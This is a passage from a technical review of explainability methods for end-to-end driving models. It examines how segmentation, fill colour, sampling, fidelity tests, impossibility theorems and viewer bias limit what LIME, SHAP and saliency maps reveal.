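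*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) notes that the computation needed for the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of segments, which soon makes it impossible. Sixty superpixels have about 10¹⁸ combinations. Kernel SHAP therefore uses a random sample of combinations, as LIME does, so its scores can also vary from run to run.

### How the cuts change the scores

A superpixel algorithm may cut one pedestrian into several superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the effect for a simple detector that responds only if a whole shape is visible. A superpixel that contains the whole shape scores 1, but if the shape spans *p* superpixels, each scores about 1/2^(*p*−1) when the kernel is wide, even if it contains only a sliver of the shape. Each piece of a pedestrian cut into five would score about 1/16, so a less important object that forms a single superpixel could easily outrank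 all five.

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared segmentation algorithms on 85 blood-cell images that a network had correctly classified as infected with malaria. For each image, they scored from 0 to 1 how much LIME's top superpixel overlapped with the region a person had marked as relevant.

| Segmentation | Average overlap |
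|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 |

The network was the same throughout, so the differences come from LIME. The test measures agreement with a person, which is closer to persuasibility than to fidelity. Schallner and colleagues also tuned every algorithm except the default quickshift to maximise this overlap. The table shows how much an engineer can make an explanation look better by changing the segmentation settings, without learning anything new about the network.

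More direct evidence comes from scanned documents. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a network that sorts pages into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. They compared quickshift and SLIC superpixels with boxes that a text-recognition program had drawn around the printed text. They repeated LIME with different random samples and measured how closely the rankings of the regions agreed, with a correlation of 1 meaning identical rankings. The average correlation was 0.43 for quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC and 0.93 for text boxes. The linear formula accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in the network's output with quickshift, 22 per cent with SLIC and 56 per cent with text boxes.

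Earlier research had found that networks trained on these documents often rely on a printed identification code, which is irrelevant to whether a page is an invoice. Telnoff and colleagues looked for this shortcut in 60 pages. With text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the code as most important in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The superpixels had merged the small code with its background.

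This comparison somewhat favours the boxes, because it starts from pages where LIME had ranked the code first using the boxes. But a traffic light in a wide camera image is also a small object that can decide the output, and a superpixel can just as easily merge it with a building or a tree. Smaller patches could reduce this merging, but they can also make the explanations less consistent. When Telnoff and colleagues added a fine grid of 300 cells around the text boxes, the correlation between runs fell to 0.62, below that of SLIC.

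### The fill colour

A neural network needs a value for every pixel, so LIME has to fill the hidden patches with something. The default fill, each patch's average colour, works poorly for a red traffic light, the most important object at the crossing. If a superpixel covers exactly the lit lamp, its average colour is red, so the light stays red after filling. The brake score does not change, and LIME gives the light a score near zero. Garreau and Mardaoui note that, in general, an important patch can score close to zero if the fill resembles what it covers.

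Patches filled with average colours can also keep their outlines. Sokol and Flach observed that this happens when the cuts follow the edges of objects, so a network may still recognise the shape. In their dog photograph, when only the top patch was visible and average colours filled the rest, the network gave a 77 per cent probability of an Eskimo dog. When they used black instead, that probability fell to 9 per cent and the top prediction became a Siberian husky. The switch to black also swapped the order of the two most important patches.

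The fill plays the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui show that for a smooth model, LIME's score for a superpixel resembles the sum of the integrated gradients inside it, with the fully painted-over image as the baseline. They checked this on 1,000 photographs with three large image classifiers. The two methods' top five superpixels had an average overlap of 0.35 to 0.43, compared with 0.05 for random choices. Agreement was much closer for a very small network, at 0.99. The reasons for distrusting a black baseline in road scenes therefore also apply to a black fill in LIME.

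### Kernel width, samples and the random seed

The kernel width can change the scores a lot when the image has few parts. The table below gives each cue's score in the first crossing model, without the small effect of the ridge penalty.

| Parts in the image | Kernel width | Score of each cue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 (default) | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Very wide | 0.45 |
| 60 | 0.25 (default) | About 0.44 |

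The narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the scene in which both cues are hidden, so the explanation shows how much the brake score drops when one cue is hidden and the other stays, which is only 0.1. A wide kernel gives full weight to the scene with both cues hidden. Neither result is wrong, but a reader who doesn't know the kernel width cannot tell which one the picture shows.

The last row has the default width but behaves like the wide kernel, because LIME decides by coin toss whether to hide each superpixel, which hides about half of the 60 in nearly every image. The pedestrian is therefore missing from about half of the images used to score the light. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) show in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* that with many superpixels, almost no altered image lies close to the original. With 100 superpixels, the chance of hiding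 fewer than a quarter of them is below one in ten million. LIME's explanation is therefore not very local, since it describes how the model reacts to road scenes with about half of their surface painted over, which are out-of-distribution inputs unlike anything in the training data.

Rashid and colleagues increased the number of superpixels from 50 to 200 in one of their examples, a photograph of a hyena. The network's output varied less and less between altered images, and LIME's scores became small and nearly uniform. They propose drawing the number of superpixels to hide with every number in the range equally likely, then correcting the weights for this choice. With the correction, LIME still estimates the same coefficients, so the new sampling can reduce noise but does not make LIME more local.

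More samples also reduce the noise, but they require more runs of the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image classifier. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the scores converge as the number of samples grows, but their proof requires a number of samples that grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. They call this guarantee quite poor for images with many superpixels, and real runs need far fewer samples.

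Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same picture every time, but another seed might still give a different one. Sokol and Flach call this an illusion of stability. A better check is to run LIME with several seeds and report how much the scores vary, though this covers only part of the uncertainty. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, lists two other sources: how close the samples are to the original image, and how the explained model varies across inputs.

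### Steering, paths and consecutive frames

In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) classify local approximation, which LIME uses, as a saliency method for end-to-end driving. However, the experiments described above all used image classifiers, and LIME needs some changes to work with a driving model's output.

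For a steering angle, LIME's default display, like Grad-CAM's map, shows only positive scores, so it leaves out everything that pushed the angle in one of the two directions. An engineer should show both signs in different colours. As with Grad-CAM, the engineer must first reduce a planned path to one number.

LIME is harder to apply to consecutive frames. Superpixel algorithms divide each frame separately, so patch 17 may be part of a pedestrian in one frame and road in the next. If LIME hides the pedestrian in only one frame, she remains visible in the others and appears to flicker. More images also mean more switches. XPeng's model receives 28 images at once, and 60 superpixels in each would give 1,680 coefficients. A thousand altered inputs cannot determine that many. Ridge regression would still return values for them, but those values would depend partly on the penalty.

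Tracked masks would solve much of this. A program follows each object across frames and cameras, and a single switch hides it in all of them. A scene with a dozen objects then has a dozen switches, so LIME can in principle still be used on consecutive frames. The fill becomes more of a problem, though, because the model may still respond to a pedestrian-shaped grey patch crossing the road at walking pace as it would to a pedestrian.

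A single switch also removes the pedestrian's appearance and her movement together. An engineer could test whether her movement mattered by using one switch for the newest frame and another for the older ones. But hiding her only in the older frames makes her appear suddenly in the newest one, which is itself a reason to brake.

### Segments that match objects

Several methods keep LIME's formula but replace its superpixels. In *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021), the user draws an object's outline or uploads a ready-made mask, and the program then divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately. The paper suggests this approach for scenes such as a city street partly hidden by branches, where automatic superpixels mix different objects.

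They also added noise to images of handwritten digits and found that LIMEcraft's scores changed less than LIME's when the noise was strong. Part of that stability comes from the hand-drawn outline, which stayed the same while LIME had to divide each noisy image again. In a study with 20 people, LIMEcraft got better ratings than LIME on every question, though participants were divided on whether they would use it in future. These ratings measure how persuasive people find the explanations. Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge a more serious risk: users do not outline what they do not expect to matter, so an engineer who doesn't suspect that the van matters will not outline it.

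DSEG-LIME gets its segments from Segment Anything, a large network that outlines objects without needing a list of what to find. The method, described in *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024), arranges the overlapping outlines in a hierarchy, with a car's doors and windscreen grouped under the car. LIME first scores the whole objects, and the user can then have the most important ones split into parts and scored again. Knab, Marton and Bartelt report better results than other segmentation methods on several measures for standard image classifiers.

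Knab and colleagues discard segments smaller than 500 pixels and assign the leftover areas to the nearest remaining segment. In a road scene, a traffic light 15 pixels wide and 30 pixels high covers 450 pixels, so it would become part of a neighboring segment. The user can lower the threshold, but this produces more segments and noisier scores.

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun et al., 2023) also uses Segment Anything but scores the segments with Shapley values. These divide the credit among segments differently, though the method still has to choose what to paint over a hidden object. *LCE* (2024), which applies a similar method to ultrasound images, describes a network that classified an entirely black image as a benign tumour with 96 per cent probability. Each patch painted black could therefore count as evidence for "benign", whatever lay underneath.

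## Tests of whether the maps match what the model uses

Developers often judge a saliency map by eye. *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares several driving networks by their Grad-CAM maps and counts it in a network's favour when the highlights fall on the centre of the road or the car in front. One map, meant to show how a network recognised a red traffic light, covers the traffic light but misses its red lamp. The network may have recognised the colour from something else, or the map may be wrong. To find out which, someone has to change the image or the network and check whether the output and the map respond as they should.

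### Moving or hiding the marked regions

Bojarski and colleagues on the PilotNet team tested the saliency maps by moving parts of the image. They took the VisualBackProp map of a road scene, kept every pixel above a threshold, and widened the resulting regions by 30 pixels, an amount they found by trial and error. They shifted only these regions sideways and recorded the change in steering. Then they shifted only the background, and finally the whole image.

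Shifting the regions that VisualBackProp marked changed the median steering output across 200 images in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect, although the paper shows this only as curves, without numbers. VisualBackProp makes its maps without using the steering angle, so this is evidence that they find places that matter for steering.

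This result is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The team did not report the same test for a simpler way of marking the image, such as an edge detector, which might also have passed because lane lines and the bases of cars are strong edges. The team also moved all the marked regions together, so if the lane lines accounted for the entire change in steering, the test would not have shown that a highlighted bush had no effect.

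The steering network in Kim and Canny's *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) assigns an attention weight to each cell of a 10-by-20 grid over the image. To test which regions affected its steering, Kim and Canny scattered 500 points over the attention map, more densely where the weights were high, and grouped points close together in space and time into blobs. They then blacked out the pixels inside one blob at a time, reran the network, and measured how much worse its steering became.

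On one dataset, 62 per cent of the blobs had no significant effect on the steering, and on another 58 per cent. Kim and Canny explain that an attention layer has to pick out everything that might matter, and later layers determine what does. It may give weight to trees and bushes, for example, because road signs often stand in that part of the image. The raw attention map therefore shows everything that might affect the steering, not only what does.

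Some of those blobs may have been backups for other cues, however. At the invented crossing, the model's braking score is 0.9 with both a red light and a pedestrian, and 0.8 with either alone. Hiding either one lowers the score by only 0.1. With a cut-off above 0.1, this test would discard both, although they are the only things that make the car brake. The two lane lines of a motorway could be backups for each other in the same way.

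Kim and Canny recorded the loss of accuracy against the human driver's steering, so a blob whose masking changed the steering without making it less accurate would count as having no effect. The test can also overstate a blob's effect, because a black patch on the road may disturb the steering even if the network never used what was underneath.

### The deletion curve

A deletion test partly addresses the backup problem by hiding regions cumulatively, starting with the one the map ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the output should fall sharply early in the test. Here is the calculation for the crossing, which also has a parked van that never affects the braking.

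| Order of removal | Brake score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Light, pedestrian, van | 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.425 |
| Light, van, pedestrian | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.625 |
| Van, light, pedestrian | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0 | 0.65 |

A lower average is better. Only the order of the scores counts, so a map can get a perfect result with misleading scores. RISE, for example, gives the irrelevant van a high score but still ranks it last.

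Zhu and colleagues used a deletion test to compare SNNA, their method for transformers, with five others. They took 1,000 street scenes and hid up to the top 20 per cent of each image. Their score adds up the average accuracy at each stage:

AUPC = Σₖ (1/*N*) Σᵢ Acc(*f*(*x*ᵢ with its top *k* per cent hidden))

Here *N* is the number of images, and Acc is the share of the four driving actions that the model labels correctly. Each patch was hidden in three ways: by painting it with the image's average colour, by replacing its token with zeros, or by zeroing the attention to it.

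| Method | Average colour | Zero token | Zero attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 673 | 681 | 711 |
| Attention × gradient | 670 | 666 | 673 |
| Attention × value vectors | 661 | 658 | 653 |
| Attention and gradients, all layers | 655 | 653 | 653 |
| The same, × integrated gradients | 652 | 653 | 656 |
| SNNA | 644 | 643 | 650 |

SNNA has the best score in every column, but it beats the runner-up by only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, and the scores have no margins of error. The runner-up also depends on which way of hiding is used. The clearest result is that raw attention weights come last in every column, which fits what Kim and Canny found. The table includes no random ranking for comparison, so it does not show how much better than chance any of the six rankings is.

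Accuracy can also miss the effect of hiding a patch. Hiding it might cut the model's score for "slow down" from 0.95 to 0.55, but accuracy stays the same if 0.55 still counts as a yes.

A more basic problem is that a street scene with a fifth of it painted over is an out-of-distribution input. When accuracy falls, the model may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be failing because the image is so unlike its training data. Zhu and colleagues avoid black patches for this reason, since a network might respond to the edges of the black area. Patches of average colour are less extreme but still don't look like anything on a real road. Setting attention to zero avoids visible patches, but it puts the network's inner layers into a state that did not occur in training. Zhu and colleagues concede that the field lacks credible measures for comparing explanation methods.

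*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a way round this that Hooker and colleagues proposed. They remove the top-ranked pixels from the training images too and train a new network on them, so that damaged images are normal for it. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels carried useful information.

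However, the retrained network may rely on different parts of the image than the network in the car. Suppose the original network steers by the left lane line, and a correct map marks that line. If the left line is removed from every image, the retrained network can learn to steer by the right one. Its accuracy then hardly drops, so the map fails the test even though it is correct.

### Randomising the network

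*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps by erasing what a network had learned while keeping the images the same. The first test replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, block by block, from the output back towards the image, and redrew the map after each step. If the map still looks similar after the weights are randomized, it cannot help anyone find a fault in the trained network.

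"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compares the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled image labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The equivalent for a driving model would be to shuffle the steering angles among the recorded training frames.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed nearly the same when the model's weights were random. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each layer on the way back to the image, and Guided Grad-CAM builds on it.

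In an integrated gradients map of one photograph, the outline of a bird stayed recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomised. But when the scores' signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline persists because each score includes the pixel's difference from the baseline, so features of the photograph remain visible whatever the gradients are. A recognisable cyclist in such a map is therefore weak evidence that the network used the cyclist. Displaying the scores without their signs removes the part of the map that depends most clearly on the network.

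Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained network, on the same photographs. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

They did not test VisualBackProp, but it would fail the first few steps, because it ignores PilotNet's fully connected layers.

Later papers dispute how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the images. If a photograph contains one prominent object, a trained and a random network may both respond to its outline, so similar maps are weak evidence about the method. The paper instead combines several objects in one image, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. On these images, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass, since both highlight the object that decides the label. *Shortcomings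 of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises randomising from the output layer down.

Passing a randomisation test is even weaker evidence than failing one, because the test can detect a map that ignores the network but cannot show that a map describes the network correctly. For example, a method that turned the network's weights into an arbitrary pattern of dots would pass the first test, since new weights would give new dots. The original tests also used image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them to networks that locate objects, which are closer to driving models but still do not output a steering angle or a path.

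### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better methods may not remove all of these doubts. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that some widely used attribution methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The theorem covers methods that are both complete (the scores add up to the change in output) and linear (the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps), such as integrated gradients and SHAP. The models must come from a moderately rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet.

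Complete methods can give identical explanations for models that behave differently on similar inputs. Suppose a model's brake score depends only on the redness *r* of a traffic light, and is 0 at *r* = 0 and 1 at *r* = 0.8. At *r* = 0.8, every complete method must give redness a score of 1, whatever the model does in between. One such model reaches full braking at *r* = 0.5, so it would also brake fully for a slightly paler light at *r* = 0.7. Another has a brake score of 0 until *r* = 0.7, after which the score rises steeply, so it would drive through the paler light. An engineer couldn't tell from the explanations which model would brake for a faded light.

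Running each model once at *r* = 0.7 would answer the question. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then testing it by running the model on suitable inputs. They find that this can beat many more complicated attribution methods.

The theorem proves that these methods can fail, but not how often they fail on trained driving networks. It doesn't apply to Grad-CAM or LIME, because they are not complete, but this doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the result as unsurprising, because a linear summary cannot capture a function made of many different linear pieces.

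*Sum-of-Parts* then proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. This result may matter more for road images, because the pixels of a single car form such a group. The paper also has a positive result for attributions that score groups of features together.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every feature in order) at once. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. Suppose an engineer trains the same steering network twice, and one copy relies on the left lane line and the other on the right. A ranking that stays the same for both copies must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two lines unranked relative to each other.

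### Maps as a warning signal

These tests and theorems concern what a person can conclude from a map. A map might still be useful to a monitoring program. If the maps for bad decisions differ statistically from those for good ones, the program can raise an alarm even if nobody knows what the highlighted areas mean.

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the size of PilotNet's steering errors, either from the camera images or from their saliency maps. The network predicted error size more accurately from the maps. It was also better at catching errors of more than five degrees, the point at which the system would ask the driver to take over.

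ThirdEye, which Stocco, Nunes and colleagues published in 2022, does not need examples of failures. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes how ThirdEye turns an attention map into a suspicion score. One version averages the map's pixels. Another uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a picture and rebuild it. If the autoencoder rebuilds a map badly, the map is probably unlike those from normal driving. A score above a threshold triggers a warning. An older system, SelfOracle, applies the autoencoder method to the camera images, so it can detect an unusual scene but not how the driving model processed it.

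Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* that attention maps may not reflect the evidence behind a decision, particularly in modern planners with many components. They build their own maps by hiding parts of the images from six cameras and observing how the planned path changes.

1. Cut all six images into superpixels and merge neighbouring ones into larger groups.
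2. Starting from nothing, keep adding the group that most improves the score *F* below, until the groups are in order.
3. Rank the superpixels inside each group in the same way, treating all higher-ranked groups as already selected.
4. Give each superpixel the improvement in *F* that it brought when it joined.

For a set of regions *S*, the score is

*F*(*S*) = −λ₁ · ‖path with only *S* visible − original path‖ + λ₂ · ‖path with *S* hidden − original path‖

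The bars stand for the distance between two paths, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two terms. A set of regions scores well if the planner produces nearly the same path from those regions alone and a very different path without them.

Yang and colleagues then reduce each map to three numbers. They rescale the magnitudes of the scores to sum to 1 over all pixels of all cameras, and call each pixel's share *p*.

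- Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, is low when a few places hold most of the total.
- Spatial variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their centre within each camera's image. It is low when they sit close together.
- The Gini coefficient is Σ|*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ| / (12 Σ*m*ᵢ), where *m*ᵢ is the total for camera *i* and the upper sum runs over all pairs of the six cameras. It is high when one or two cameras dominate.

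The idea is that a planner that relies on very little evidence is fragile because a small obstruction could change its path. Low entropy, low variance and a high Gini coefficient should therefore be warning signs.

They tested this on three published planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, using 150 recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset. They measured risk in two ways, by the average distance between the planned path and the path the car actually took, and by whether the planned path would have hit an obstacle. A simple regression combined the three numbers into one risk score.

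The rank correlation between the risk score and the path error was 0.30 to 0.31 for all three planners, so the score accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the ranks. Collisions were easier to predict. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with a collision gets a higher risk score than one without, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Planner | Number and layout of objects | Three map statistics | Three map statistics, unseen scenes | Same statistics from RISE maps |
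|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| UniAD | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| GenAD | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The first column matters because crowded scenes might produce both unusual maps and collisions. The number and spread of objects predict collisions much less well than the maps do, so the maps add information beyond crowding. For the third column, Yang and colleagues fitted the regression on 80 per cent of the scenes and tested it on the rest, averaging over 20 random splits. The most informative statistic was entropy for BridgeAD and UniAD but spatial variance for GenAD, so a monitor would probably need refitting for each new planner.

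In the unseen scenes, an engineer who flagged the riskiest 10 per cent of moments would have caught 40 to 42 per cent of the tenth with the largest path errors, four times as many as by chance. More than half of the flags would have fallen on moments outside that tenth. Flagging 20 per cent of moments would have caught 61 to 64 per cent of it.

For UniAD, the car's speed alone correlated better with the path error than the three map statistics together, though speed is much easier to obtain. The rank correlations were 0.40 for speed and 0.30 for the statistics. Combining the statistics with speed and nine other facts about the scene raised the correlation to 0.48, so the maps still contributed. Speed was almost useless for predicting the other two planners' errors.

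Yang and colleagues tested whether their maps were faithful with a deletion test and an insertion test, which starts with everything hidden and reveals the top regions first. Their maps beat RISE on both tests for every planner. On deletion, where lower is better, their maps scored 0.11 to 0.21 and RISE scored 0.25 to 0.42. This advantage is partly built in, because their search scores regions on nearly the same effects that the two tests measure, using the same masking.

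Warnings based on RISE's maps were also weaker, which Yang and colleagues consider consistent with the maps' lower fidelity. However, RISE's collision warnings were best on GenAD, where its insertion score was worst (0.59). The planners differ in other ways, so this does not refute the link between fidelity and warning quality, but a useful alarm may need less fidelity than an explanation for an engineer does.

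All of this used recordings, so no planner drove the paths it planned, and no other road user reacted to them. Yang and colleagues warn against reading the AUROC as a safety certificate. The AUROC also does not show how many false alarms would accompany each real warning, which depends on how rare collisions are. The method is currently too slow to use in a moving car, since one map takes between 174 seconds for GenAD and 1,270 seconds for UniAD. An engineer could use it to choose which recordings to review, though processing a thousand moments one after another would take about two days even with GenAD.

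## Why an important region is not yet a reason

Suppose a saliency map has perfect fidelity, so that every score measures exactly how much that pixel contributed to the output. For the car that brakes at the crossing, the map has bright spots on the traffic light and the pedestrian. An engineer can see from the map where the model found the information it used, but not what it found there or why that made the car brake. *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this as knowing "where" without knowing "what", and points out that it leaves the interpretation to the user.

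### Colour, edges and movement

Three models could follow different rules but all give a brake score of 0.8 at a red traffic light and 0 when the light is missing. If the baseline is the same scene without the light, integrated gradients must attribute a total of 0.8 to the light for all three.

| The model brakes for | Score of the light on the map | Brake score at a green light | Brake score at a red circle on a billboard |
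|---|---|---|---|
| Red traffic lights | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Any traffic light | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Anything round and red | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The maps might differ in how they divide the 0.8 between the lamp and its housing, but few readers could work out the rule from that difference. Changing the scene immediately distinguishes the three models.

Shi and colleagues found something close to the last case in a network they had trained on labelled street scenes. In one of their explanations, a green reflection on a building appeared to have contributed to a decision to drive forward. When they then added red circles to the view ahead, the attribution maps highlighted the circles, the network braked by mistake, and 27.6 per cent of its decisions across the validation images were wrong. They conclude that the network relies mainly on colour and shape. Tests with blue circles or red squares would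 be needed to show which of the two matters more.

Some properties have no location. Motzkus and Bernhard say that a heat map can hardly display hue, lighting or weather. If a model brakes earlier because the road is wet, a correct map may show only a faint glow over most of the image.

Neighbouring objects can also merge into one bright area. In one of Shi and colleagues' scenes, a traffic light overlaps with a building, and the heat map alone does not show which of them mattered. In another, the map does not separate the road from the kerb. A sharper map would help only partly, because networks often respond to outlines, which depend on the contrast between an object and its background. If a woman in a dark coat stands in front of a white van, the pixels on both sides of the edge help the network detect her. A correct map therefore marks part of the van, even though a white wall would have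 had the same effect.

Movement is even harder to show on a map, because no single frame contains it. Suppose a model detects that the car ahead is getting closer by comparing its width in two frames, with a brake score of 0.1 × (new width − old width). If the car grows from 40 to 44 pixels, the brake score is 0.4. With a baseline of zero width, integrated gradients give the car an attribution of +4.4 in the newer frame and −4.0 in the older one. If the car stays 44 pixels wide, the attributions are +4.4 and −4.4, and the model does not brake. The two maps look almost the same, and a display that shows only the newest frame, like XPeng's, would be identical for both. A reader might also take the negative attribution to mean that the older view of the car counted against braking, when the model used only the difference in width.

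Motzkus and Bernhard found a real example in GTRS, a planner that scores a large set of candidate paths. Its input image shows two moments side by side, and two of the features they extracted from its internal activity each marked the car ahead at a different moment. They take this as a hint that the model distinguishes between the two moments. It is still unclear whether the model used the car's change in size, its position or its brake lights.

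### Relations, absences and several causes

Right of way is a relation between road users, so it has no pixels of its own. A hypothetical model waits at a junction only if its own road has a give-way line and another car is approaching. Its brake score is 0.9 with both cues and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients gives each cue a score of 0.45, the same as at the invented crossing, where either cue was enough. LIME's scores are also the same in both cases.

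Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, studied this problem using artificial data whose labels follow from combinations of "and" and "or", which makes it possible to work out which inputs matter. Every saliency method they analysed missed some of the necessary information in some scenarios. They recommend also scoring pairs of inputs, to show how the inputs interact. A simple version of such a score is

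interaction = *f*(both) − *f*(only the first) − *f*(only the second) + *f*(neither)

At the crossing, this is 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.7, and the negative value indicates that one cue can replace the other. At the junction, it is +0.9, which indicates that the model needs both. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 66 for a dozen objects to about 500 billion for a million pixels. Even a correct +0.9 does not show which rule the model learned. It may have learned who has priority, or only that drivers in its training data stopped at such lines when another car was in view.

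The reason to accelerate on an open road may be the absence of obstacles, in which case the map can mark only asphalt. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) calls a factor whose absence is necessary for the conclusion a "pertinent negative". In its medical example, cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum points to flu.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, explain how a network can respond to the absence of something. A neuron that does this needs a negative connection from a neuron that detects the missing thing, and some other source of activity. In a driving model, the visible road might activate a "go" neuron, while a detector for stopped cars suppresses it. On a clear road, the detector is inactive and the car accelerates. Attribution methods score only what is in the image, so they cannot show that a stopped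 car would have prevented the acceleration.

Hesse and colleagues propose computing the map for the same output on other images. In a scene with a blocked lane, the stopped car should get a negative score for "accelerate". They warn that attributions are noisy, so a negative score is not proof. They tested the idea on image classifiers and on a small hand-built network that responds to rightward movement but not to movement in both directions. Standard maps did not reveal that leftward movement suppressed the network's response, but the new maps did. An engineer could also use integrated gradients with a stopped car in the baseline image, which would give credit to the empty asphalt, but they would have to think of the stopped car first.

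The problem is built into some planners. GTRS has a separate output for traffic-light compliance, and Motzkus and Bernhard found that it gives the highest score when the scene contains no traffic light. A map of that score has no evidence to mark. They suggest examining the scenes with the lowest scores instead, and designing future models to score violations, because a violation gives the map something to mark.

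Motzkus and Bernhard also object that driving decisions depend on several factors, while saliency maps highlight only the most prominent one. This can happen even if every score is correct. Suppose a cyclist, a pedestrian and a lane line have scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The scores are usually divided by the largest one, which gives brightness values of 1, 0.33 and 0.17. A display that hides everything below 0.5 then shows only the cyclist.

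A single object can also affect a planner in several ways. In GTRS, features that respond to a car ahead influence each of the planner's scores, including those for collisions, progress, lane keeping and traffic-light compliance. Motzkus and Bernhard think the link to traffic-light compliance comes from a coincidence in the data, since a car close ahead often means there is a junction. A bright spot on the car in a saliency map could therefore mean that the model treats the car as an obstacle or as a substitute for a red light, and an engineer would want to correct only the second.

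### How viewers fill the gaps

According to *See What I Mean?* (2025), a person reading a heat map notices the most prominent red area and remembers that red stands for importance. They then use what they know about the model, the data and the explanation method to interpret the map. Most of the meaning comes from this last step, and so from the viewer. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) lists the need for interpretation as a drawback of saliency maps and rates their interpretability as low.

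Viewers tend to judge a map by whether it fits the object they expect. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) gives the example of a photograph of a beagle on grass. If the highlights cover the dog well enough, a viewer concludes that the network predicts "beagle", although it may predict "grass". Viewers were also more likely to accept that a map matched the object when most of the map's values were close to either the minimum or the maximum.

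This invites confirmation bias, which Schwenke and Atzmueller describe as finding an explanation plausible just because one expected it. *PCEvE* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about maps of drawings of people, where the viewer has to work out whether the hair, the body or a hand mattered. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a faulty car that stops whenever it rains. A passenger will be happier to hear that it stopped for a red light, because cars are supposed to do that. In that example a program writes the explanation, but someone looking at a saliency map can arrive at the same wrong explanation on their own. If the whole image glows faintly because of the rain, a viewer who expects the red light to matter will notice the glow on the red light.

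Explanations that match what engineers expect are also the least likely to be checked. An engineer will investigate a saliency map that highlights a billboard, but has little reason to investigate one that highlights a red light.

### Atrey, Clary and Jensen's experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test their interpretations of saliency maps, and then tested three themselves. They reviewed 11 papers on game-playing agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error to choose actions from images of the screen, and found 46 claims based on saliency maps. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

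Some of the claims come close to driving. In the racing game Enduro, a saliency map led researchers to claim that the agent recognised dawn from the grey sky and orange mountains and got ready for the next race. They also wrote that it "celebrates in advance" when it had nearly passed enough cars. Atrey and colleagues object that many such claims are impossible to refute, because nobody has said what observation would count against them. They recommend putting every claim into a fixed form:

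{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

They then changed the objects in the game itself, using ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. The game draws the new screen as usual, so the agent sees a normal image instead of one with a grey patch. They made one type of saliency map from gradients, one by blurring small regions, and one by hiding whole objects.

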